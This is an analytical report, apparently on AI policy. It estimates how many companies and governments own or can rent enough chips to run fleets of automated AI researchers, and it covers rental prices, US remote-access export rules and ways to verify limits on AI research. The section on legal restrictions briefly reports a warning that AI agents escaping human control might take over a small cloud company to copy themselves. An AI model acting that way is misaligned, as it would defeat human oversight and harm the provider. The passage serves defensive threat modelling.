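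A small experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a better model helps a researcher. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 have similar compute multipliers in TasteVal. If they are also similarly helpful, a team that relies on K3 would be at about the same disadvantage to a team with Fable 5.

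The best estimate of the speed-up in AI research as a whole is still METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. Nobody has measured how much of Anthropic's speed-up would remain with a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

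### Automated research for a few thousand dollars

Research agents on small budgets have achieved the most in post-training. In *Athanor* (2026), agents carried out post-training research from start to finish, using public data and about $12,000 of GPU time and inference. Their clearest limit was a lack of variety in their ideas, which extra copies of the same model don't easily fix. *Athanor* predicts that anyone with tokens and GPUs will be able to have agents post-train a model, as long as a computer can score the behaviour they want.

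Researchers already use open-weight models for automated AI research. All three general-purpose agent systems compared in *RSI-Master* (2026) ran on Kimi K3. They had 12 hours to improve either a 4-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 or a 35-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H20s. At $2.50 an hour, the H100 would cost $30. But the agents could also call other models at up to 2 million tokens a minute, or 1.44 billion tokens over the run, so inference could easily have cost more than the chips used for training.

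*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) compared Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model had five rounds to choose training data and settings that would improve a small model in several subjects. The closed models ran three times in each configuration and DeepSeek only once, so the results are weak evidence for ranking them.

Better organisation can make a small token budget go further, but not always. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to speed up a program that runs on AI chips, and their system matched the best rival's final result with 14.5 times fewer tokens. On four long software tasks, however, it trailed the best rival after 175 million tokens and led only after 700 million. A group limited to the smaller budget would have done better with the simpler set-up.

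| Study | Budget | Open-weight models used as researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 40 H100-hours per run | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Kimi K2.5, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Owen and Bye | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | none |
| Huxiu | 6 days and $3,000 of computing per paper | none |
| *RSI-Master* | 12 hours on one H100 or eight H20s | Kimi K3 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 5 rounds of up to 15 million training tokens | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
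| Zhang and colleagues | 700 million tokens on the software tasks | none |

It is much less clear whether gains from small-scale research on pre-training would hold at larger scale. One example task published by Jaffe and Sherburn involves training a model with 33.5 million parameters on 500 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one run needs about 10¹⁷ operations. That is a billionth of the 10²⁶ operations assumed earlier for a full-size run, a gap that would make extrapolation difficult for any method. TasteVal doesn't test whether the winning solutions also improve larger models.

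### Dettmers's case for university laboratories

Tim Dettmers, who runs a university AI laboratory, expects the most exciting work of the next decade to come from university laboratories, partly because their resources are limited (Dettmers, 2026). He writes in *dlab Open Source Week* that many doctoral students want to leave for the big AI companies because they believe the future of research belongs to whoever has the most GPUs.

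The argument is that agents have cut the time an individual project takes from a year to weeks or days, so the difficult part is now building a set of tools that work together. Universities are free to build these tools and give them away. They also have a reason to make models run on hardware that ordinary people own, which lets more people do research.

In one of Dettmers's examples from the laboratory's own work, an agent rewrote the software for running a model on a Mac without human feedback. The 35-billion-parameter model then produced 450 tokens a second at 1.5 bits per weight, using about a tenth of the usual memory. If the same compression worked on Kimi K3, its weights would take 525 gigabytes and fit on seven H100s instead of 20, by this report's calculation. That would be a large saving for small holders of computing power, though such heavy compression might make K3 a worse researcher.

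Dettmers also asked an agent to find and work on a problem in bioinformatics, a field Dettmers knew little about. In about two hours on a lab machine, the agent developed what Dettmers calls the best heuristic method in the literature and found errors in the data that researchers use to evaluate such methods. Expensive trained models still gave better results.

But Dettmers had told the agent to look for a problem where progress would be fast and evaluation could run on the laboratory's own hardware. The example shows that agents can do useful work on problems selected to suit them. The software for the Mac has the same advantage, because anyone can measure its speed within seconds. Similarly, Epoch AI detected an acceleration in general AI progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. It warns that progress on other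 kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Even if low-budget research concentrates on problems whose solutions take little compute to check, a university laboratory can still do a great deal. Such problems include faster inference, better compression and some kinds of post-training, and progress on them reduces the compute that everyone working with open weights needs for further research. They don't include new designs for very large models, which a laboratory with few chips would need someone else's hardware to test.

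## Which companies have enough chips

Anyone with a few chips can work on problems whose solutions take little computing power to check, but running a medium or large fleet of model copies takes far more hardware. In the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.6, 10,000 copies needed about 200 to 2,400 modern chips (Nvidia GB200s or similar), and a million copies needed 20,000 to 240,000. Few companies publish how many chips they have, so outsiders estimate the totals from sales, spending, electricity use and satellite images.

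### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were operating. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver the chips, often to a company that assembles servers, and the servers then take weeks or months to get running in a data centre. The estimate is 16 million if that delay is three months and 12 million if it is six.

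*Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's AI computing capacity on 31 March 2026 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By late November it was probably 35 to 40 million, by this report's rough calculation. That calculation is based on the 99 large data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The five largest average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so all 99 might hold 16 or 17 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered about 44% of the world's AI computing power in September.

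### The five largest developers

In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had ended 2025 with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic with over 1 million and xAI (now SpaceXAI, a part of SpaceX) with 600,000 to 700,000. The table gives Epoch AI's more detailed estimates from September, with 90% intervals. The last column is this report's calculation of the share of each developer's 2025 total that a fleet of a million copies would use. A GB200 does as much arithmetic as about 2.5 H100s, so the fleet would need 51,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents.

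| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | News from 2026 | Share for a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | planned to triple its spending on computing, to $50 billion | 3–35% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | Google agreed to rent about 280,000 more from SpaceX | 3–38% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | at least 1.7 million by mid-year | 4–51% |
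| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | Meta's Prometheus site alone held 770,000 by November | 5–61% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | about 1.1 million by mid-year | 8–99% |

All five could therefore run a large fleet, although at the high estimate SpaceXAI would have needed nearly every chip it had at the end of 2025.

The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed its data centre capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud computing bill gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic's reported computing bill was only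 42% of OpenAI's, so the memo's number may have been too high, or Anthropic may have used cheaper chips and added many of them late in the year. The mid-2026 figure for Anthropic is this report's sum of the 2025 estimate and two known additions: 280,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and 200,000 at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Google and Meta own far more chips than their laboratories use. Google had bought about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and about 3.4 million of them were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Google's Gemini models as well as chips rented to others. Allowing for this, Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 46% of Google's running chips, with a range of 32% to 67%. Meta had bought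 about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and its laboratory used roughly half of those that were running. The rest mostly ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for users.

### Who uses the rest

Epoch AI concluded in May that these five developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the total if 16 million were operating and 51% if only 12 million were. The conclusion therefore holds unless chips typically took around six months to install, which would reduce the number operating to about 12 million.

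The share is this low partly because recommendation systems, image and video generators, robotics and biology use the same chips, as do smaller developers of language models and companies that host open-weight ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent almost all of their hardware, and only recently had enough revenue to rent this much. In 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold while the world's grew threefold. If the two companies together kept growing fourfold a year from a 20% share, and the world's total kept growing threefold, they would use 40% of the total in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

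Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Among the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, CoreWeave is the largest, with about 852,000 H100-equivalents. Dozens of others, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, probably own most of the remaining Nvidia chips.

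#### How much could move to research

To run AI researchers on these chips, a company would first have to stop using the chips for something else. OpenAI could do this easily at the low estimate. It used about half of its computing power, some 870,000 H100-equivalents, for research and development in 2025, and a million copies could need as little as 6% of that amount. At the high estimate they would need 70%, leaving little for experiments.

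Google and Meta could move chips from other businesses. By this report's calculation, a tenth of Google's running chips would equal about 135,000 GB200s, well within the range for a large fleet. But those businesses are profitable. Meta's advertising brings in over $200 billion a year, and the company credits its recommendation systems with much of the growth in the time people spend on its apps. A short research project might justify the lost revenue, but permanently moving half the chips would be harder to justify.

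Cloud companies have less freedom because they often commit their chips to customers for years at a time. SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical. Even fairly small providers make long commitments. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, which is about a quarter of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

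A company can sometimes get a large block of chips quickly if it pays enough. In May, Anthropic, which already had over a million H100-equivalents, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone could run five million copies of K2.6 at the low estimate of chips needed per copy, but fewer than a million at the high estimate.

### Chinese developers and cloud companies

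China's chips are harder to count because some arrived illegally and others are abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources to get about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (193,500 to 1.3 million) |
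| Chinese chips, mostly Huawei's | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) |

A separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, produced nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk considers its own estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain. News of a single alleged scheme, involving executives of the server maker Supermicro, raised the median estimate of smuggled chips for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI gives a wider range, from 300,000 to 1.6 million.

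H100-equivalents probably understate how many copies Chinese companies could run. They measure arithmetic speed, but memory bandwidth limits how fast a model writes. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic speed and a lot of bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 ran as many copies as an H100, China's total for running copies would rise from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 4.1 million.

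Even the higher total, which many companies share, would be about a fifth less than Google alone had bought by the end of 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all use data centres in South-East Asia, and ByteDance's cluster in Johor, which Oracle runs, is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate of remote use. One or two of these companies may have enough chips to meet the high estimate of what a large fleet needs, and several probably have enough to meet the low one.

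The specialist developers that release many of the best open-weight models are much smaller. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, MiniMax's research budget would pay for about 5,000 to 11,000 chips and Z.ai's for about 8,000 to 16,000. If those are H100s, MiniMax has the equivalent of 2,100 to 4,200 modern chips and Z.ai has the equivalent of 3,200 to 6,500. By this report's calculation, each company could probably run a medium fleet of K2.6 but could not run a large one.

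Epoch AI tentatively estimates that companies could develop models with broad abilities using several times less computing power by training them on stronger models' answers. But these companies would still need as many chips as anyone else to run 10,000 copies of a model.

### Counting the owners

Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, a public dataset of over 500 large computing clusters, is a poor way to count smaller owners. It covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025, and Epoch AI no longer maintains it. Its largest entries are plans, such as a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and it leaves out the names of Chinese owners. According to Epoch AI, it also excludes any cluster with less than 1% of the computing power of the largest one at the time. Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so a new cluster would need nearly 6,000 modern chips to qualify. The dataset would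 therefore miss most of the recent owners who have enough chips for a medium fleet.

At least seven companies own more than the equivalent of 240,000 modern chips: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave. This is a minimum because it counts only companies whose installed chips are public knowledge. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists many of these companies as of July, and Epoch AI covers the largest.

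Two other companies have more than 20,000 H100-equivalents. Tesla reported 120,000 in September 2025, and Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, or about 100,000.

Another six companies pass the 2,400-chip threshold. The French developer Mistral has 13,800 Nvidia GB300s, Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 Blackwell chips in Munich, SoftBank and the South Korean company Naver have 4,000 each, and the cloud company Voltage Park has 24,000 of the older Hopper chips. The sixth is Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If these are Huawei chips, they are equivalent to about 7,000 to 15,000 modern ones. E2E Networks in India and SK Telecom in South Korea have about 1,000 chips each, enough to pass the lowest threshold of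 200.

This list is far from complete. Air Street Press found about 100,000 GB200s and GB300s in use, but Nvidia had sold 3.4 million by the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI figures used earlier. The list also has no figures for Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, which surely own thousands of chips each.

One way to estimate how many companies have enough chips is to start with the chips that the seven largest owners don't have, which came to about 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the other owners' holdings follow a power law, where the second-largest has half as many chips as the largest, the third has a third as many, and so on, the largest of them would have about 580,000 H100-equivalents, just below the highest line. The table gives this report's calculations, including the seven.

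| Fleet of K2.6 copies | Modern chips needed | Owners known by name | Estimated owners | Plausible range in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 to 24 | – | 8,000 to 20,000 | thousands to tens of thousands |
| 10,000, low estimate | 200 | 17 | 1,100 | 500 to 2,500 |
| 10,000, high estimate | 2,400 | 15 | 100 | 50 to 250 |
| 1,000,000, low estimate | 20,000 | 9 | 18 | 12 to 40 |
| 1,000,000, high estimate | 240,000 | 7 | 7 | 7 to 10 |

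OpenAI and Anthropic use other companies' chips under contract, so counting companies by chip access instead of ownership adds two companies to each row. The total number of chips stays the same because those chips are already counted under Oracle, Amazon and their other suppliers.

The ranges are judgements. The world's stock has roughly doubled since the ownership estimates, which would nearly double the numbers in the middle rows if small owners grew as fast as large ones. But universities and governments own some of the chips. Epoch AI put the private share of computing power in large clusters at 80% in 2025. The power law is also an assumption. CoreWeave cites an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI cloud companies in the United States and Europe combined. If so, the remaining group would have fewer chips at the top and more medium-sized owners than the power law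 predicts.

The age of the chips could matter more than any of this. In the AA-AgentPerf test, one GB300 ran as many agents as 41 H200s, but it counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If Tesla's 120,000 H100-equivalents were all H200s, they would run about 170,000 agents at 1.4 agents per chip, far fewer than the million that the table suggests. Better software would help, but owners of older chips can probably run far fewer agents than their H100-equivalents imply.

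Larger models would also reduce the number of owners with enough chips. Early tests of Kimi K3 suggested that a million copies with long contexts would need 1.4 million GB300s, or about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Google was probably the only company that had bought that many by the end of 2025. An owner that uses half its chips for experiments needs twice as many to run the same number of copies, which roughly halves the number of owners in the second and third rows.

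### From owning chips to doing research

Many of the owners in the table could not start a research fleet immediately. CoreWeave has enough chips for a large fleet, but two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided about 65% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If its chips are divided among customers in proportion to revenue, the remaining 35% of its end-2025 stock is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and other customers are using much of that. Telecoms companies such as Deutsche Telekom and SK Telecom also seem to have built their clusters mainly to sell computing power to others.

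Data centres have some idle capacity even when customers have booked all their chips. Epoch AI notes that large data centres use 60–80% of their maximum power on average, partly because of idle time and maintenance. Automated researchers can pause when customers need the chips and resume at night, so an owner might be able to run a fleet of them on spare hours. This suits routine work better than long training experiments, which are harder to interrupt.

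Staff and software are easier to get than chips, but getting them still takes time. A chip owner needs engineers who can serve a model with trillions of parameters efficiently, and in Nvidia's tests good software tripled the output of each chip. It also needs researchers who can choose worthwhile problems and notice when an agent's results are wrong. The leading laboratories have an advantage in hiring them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

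OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX clearly have the chips, the staff and the freedom to run a large fleet. Microsoft and Amazon have the chips and their own research teams, though Epoch AI considers their labs less advanced than Google's and Meta's. A few large Chinese companies probably qualify at the low estimate. The total is about 7 to 12 companies.

The companies with the most chips gain the least from open weights, because most of them already have strong models. An open-weight model capable of research would help companies such as Microsoft and the Chinese cloud providers more, since they have plenty of chips but may not have a model that can do the research. For the hundred or so owners with enough chips for a medium fleet, it could be the only way to get an AI researcher that no supplier can withdraw.

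## Renting chips instead of owning them

A group that owns too few chips can try to rent more. The fourth premise was that it could not get enough within months, which is true only if renting is too expensive, too slow or illegal.

### Ways to rent

Renting by the hour, with no commitment, is the most flexible option. Spot access is usually cheaper, but the provider can take the chips back at short notice. Customers who need certainty reserve chips for a fixed period. Amazon sells short prepaid reservations called Capacity Blocks, and Nvidia's B200 chips are available on one-year and two-year contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026). Customers can also pay a host per token and let it manage the chips.

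Paying per token suits a small fleet of agents. A fleet of 100 copies would get only about a sixth of the possible output from eight chips of its own, whereas a host can fill its chips by combining the copies' requests with other customers'. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, estimates the cost of running open-weight models on rented chips in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. If the chips are always busy, a million output tokens cost $0.12 to $0.35, far below hosts' median price of $1.84. At a sixth of full output, the cost would be $0.72 to $2.10 by this report's calculation, and most of the saving would disappear. A medium fleet can keep its chips busy, so its owner has good reason to rent them directly. It can also use interruptible spot access, because agents can save their work and resume later.

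Experiments are harder to do on a short rental. A host that sells tokens runs a finished model, so its customers can't use the service to train a new one. Hourly rental works for a small training run, but a large one needs many connected chips in one place for weeks, so the renter usually has to reserve them.

### Prices in late 2026

The hourly price of renting newer chips rose sharply during the autumn. The table combines Ornn's September prices, reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, with November prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes doesn't name its index, so part of the change may come from differences in how the two sources calculate prices.

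| Nvidia chip | 7 September | 28 November |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.52 |
| B300 | – | $10.85 |

The rental price also depends on the provider. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, but the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Amazon charged $6.88 on demand and $5.97 in a Capacity Block, according to IntuitionLabs, which compares providers' price lists.

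Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but in 2026 even the four-year-old H100 became more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. By May, Epoch AI put the year's increase in GPU-hour prices at about 30%. The cloud company Nebius then raised its hourly prices for four types of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% from 1 October, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

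A 30% rise is small compared with the fall in the cost of a fixed level of ability. Even if better software and models cut that cost only threefold a year, they would offset the rise in about three months, by this report's calculation.

A chip that costs more per hour can cost less for a given job. In the AA-AgentPerf test, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200 ran 1.4. At the November prices, with the B300's price standing in for the GB300's, each agent would cost about $0.19 an hour on the GB300 and $4.91 on the H200. Experiments depend mostly on arithmetic, and the older H100 is good value for that, because a B200 costs 3.2 times as much but does only about 2.5 times as much arithmetic. A group on a tight budget would therefore run its agents on new chips and many of its experiments on old ones.

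Renting can also let a small group run experiments that would take too long on its own chips. A full-size training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the newcomer in the earlier example 26 years on its 500 experiment chips. By this report's calculation, the same run needs about 112 million H100-hours, which would cost $330 million at $2.95 per H100-hour. An experiment at 1% of that size would cost $3.3 million, and one at 0.01% would cost $33,000. Finishing the full-size run in three months would require about 51,000 H100s at once, and finishing the 1% experiment in the same time would require about 510.

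### A medium fleet for a month

The next table gives this report's calculation of the monthly rent for a fleet running Kimi K2.6. It uses the earlier estimates of how many modern chips each fleet needs, the B200's November price and 730 hours of use.

| Fleet | Chips | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies | 8 to 24 | $56,000 to $167,000 |
| 10,000 copies | 200 to 2,400 | $1.4 million to $16.7 million |
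| 1,000,000 copies | 20,000 to 240,000 | $139 million to $1.7 billion |

Renting a medium fleet costs between $17 million and $200 million a year, and renting an equal number of chips for experiments would double that. A larger model would also cost more. Early tests of Kimi K3 implied that 10,000 copies with long contexts would need 14,000 chips, which would cost $111 million a month at the B300's price, though the chip count could easily be several times too high.

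Having the money to rent chips may not be enough. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip in early 2026, and customers who already had chips kept them despite the price increases. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of GPU cloud companies, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero". That must be an exaggeration, since customers were still renting H100s in October, but it suggests that a newcomer can't count on finding a large block of chips available.

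Providers don't seem to publish typical waiting times. The best guide is Google's contract with SpaceX, signed on 5 June, for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Google begins paying the full price in October, after a build-up period at a lower rate (虎嗅网, *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元*, 2026). Even Google therefore allowed about four months for full delivery.

Two hundred modern chips fill only three racks, and the copies can run in several places at once, so a group with the money could probably assemble that many within weeks. Finding 2,400 chips would probably take months and a contract of a year or more, which at November prices means committing $200 million. A large company could afford that, and the chips are only about 2% of what Google is renting from SpaceX. The fourth premise therefore looks wrong for small fleets, doubtful for medium ones, and right for fleets of a million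 copies.

These estimates assume that one group is looking for chips while demand from everyone else stays the same. But if an open-weight model capable of research were released, many groups could try to rent from the same providers in the same month. If 1,000 of them each wanted a medium fleet, together they would need between 200,000 and 2.4 million modern chips. The higher number is about 70% of the GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

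### Colossus 1 and the largest buyers

OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips. In spring 2026, Anthropic was so short of chips that it made subscribers' allowances run out faster during peak hours (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). The shortage led it to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with it.

SpaceX had chips to spare at Colossus 1 because xAI had moved the training of its Grok models to Colossus 2. Colossus 1 contained several generations of chips, which made it hard to train the models there. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Mixed chips are much less of a problem for inference, since each server can run its own copies of a model. A renter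 that wants to run agents can therefore use chips that a company training large models would prefer to avoid.

Epoch AI points out that at the initial rent of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would pay more per year than it spent on all its computing in 2025, and that the price may include a large premium. By October, the agreements had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to a comparison of Anthropic's and SpaceX's filings (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). Their total value could reach $84.5 billion (IT之家, *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, 2026).

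The contracts are less secure than these sums suggest. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, and can first give that notice in January 2027 for one agreement and in March 2027 for the other. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that the short term was SpaceX's choice and that the company might take the capacity back. If it did, Anthropic would have three months to replace hundreds of thousands of chips. A smaller renter would have fewer chips to replace but less influence with other providers.

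Large buyers can crowd out small ones by raising the price or by taking whole sites. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes of the tight supply and higher prices in 2026. Anthropic alone arranged $517 billion of computing deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The largest customers don't seem to get much of a discount. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips and some related computing resources, or about $11.50 per chip-hour by this report's calculation. A provider that can rent out that many chips at that price in a single contract has little reason to look for hundreds of small customers.

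The Colossus 1 deal may have hurt small renters less than its size suggests. Many of the chips had been idle, and without them Anthropic would probably have bid for chips elsewhere. But the deal changed what SpaceX does with its hardware. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the company now makes more than half its money from these rentals, and that Musk has warned engineers they could be fired for wasting chips.

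### What the law restricts

For most of the past two decades, United States export law covered the shipment of chips but not their remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

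A new rule narrowed that freedom on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of those places, and data centres that start serving any of these customers after receiving the chips. The Bureau decides on licences case by case and exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

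The rule measures computing power in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and linked data centres count as one. By this report's calculation, that is about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s. A medium fleet, at the high estimate of 2,400 modern chips, would be about eight times the limit.

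Data centres that already served these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The rule is in force, but the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January and could still revise it.

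The same rule requires data centres and chip exporters to find out who their customers are, including who owns or controls them. Providers can also refuse customers for their own reasons, but their checks don't stop anyone who can break into their systems. In September, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that AI agents that escaped human control might try to take over a smaller cloud company to run more copies of themselves, and he urged such companies to strengthen their defences.

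Several further measures were still only proposals in early December. A bill to extend export controls to remote access had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, 2026). Senators had proposed letting Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

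Chinese developers have much more to lose from the US limits than a French university or an American start-up. The limits are not aimed at those users, whose main obstacles are still price and supply. ChinaTalk estimated that chips in other countries made up more than a third of the computing power available to China. EconoTimes reported on 28 November that the limits could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from November into 2027 and stretch the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or longer. The limits could therefore also delay open-weight models for users elsewhere.

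The rule does not control model weights. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, along with the export classification for weights.

### Detecting research by the chips it uses

Some researchers have proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and governments would need a way to check that others were complying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 possible methods, including whistleblower rewards, inspections and automated reviews of training code. Chips and data centres matter to many of these methods because they are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical trace.

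Large experiments are the easiest to detect because they need a big cluster. Under the agreement Scher considers, inspectors would probably know about most clusters of that size and could check what their owners were training. Renting chips also leaves financial records, which intelligence agencies could examine.

Small experiments are much harder to detect. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of the new algorithms used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably detect every cluster of that size. Eight H100s now rent for about $17,000 a month, by this report's calculation, so Barnett's result is also evidence that a small holder can do some useful research on algorithms.

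Automating research would make detection even harder. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the best models today, which is few enough for governments to watch. But automated researchers are easy to copy, and a small model can run on an ordinary computer. Inspectors could scan what models write for signs of forbidden research, but inference takes so few chips that they would need to monitor nearly every cluster to have real confidence in the results.

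Scher is unsure how well countries could verify such an agreement, and warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for surveillance or political repression. Secret data centres would be the hardest problem. While research still depends on human experts, a secret project has to recruit them, and one of them might reveal it. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and a capable model. Scher therefore suggests limiting the spread of models that can do this research, as a second line of defence after preventing their development. A developer that published the weights of one would largely defeat that second defence.

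## National computing programmes

Governments can get chips in ways that private groups can't. They can build supercomputers with public money, bargain for chips with other governments and, in an emergency, take over machines they don't own. Many have started spending. In *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, excluding the United States and China, up from one project in January 2023.

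Most of these efforts are modest, and 40% of the countries have a single project. Running automated AI researchers requires working chips and the freedom to use them, and far fewer governments have both.

### What a government controls

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) covers projects in which a government invests in domestic infrastructure, models or data to depend less on other countries. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes degrees of independence, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. The projects that supply chips matter most for automated research, so a national computing programme here means one in which a government owns AI chips, pays for them or decides who uses them.

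Such a programme has four parts that a government may or may not control:

- the site, meaning the land, the building and its power supply
- the chips themselves
- the operator, which runs the machines and decides whose work goes on them
- the supply of replacements, including spare parts and newer chips

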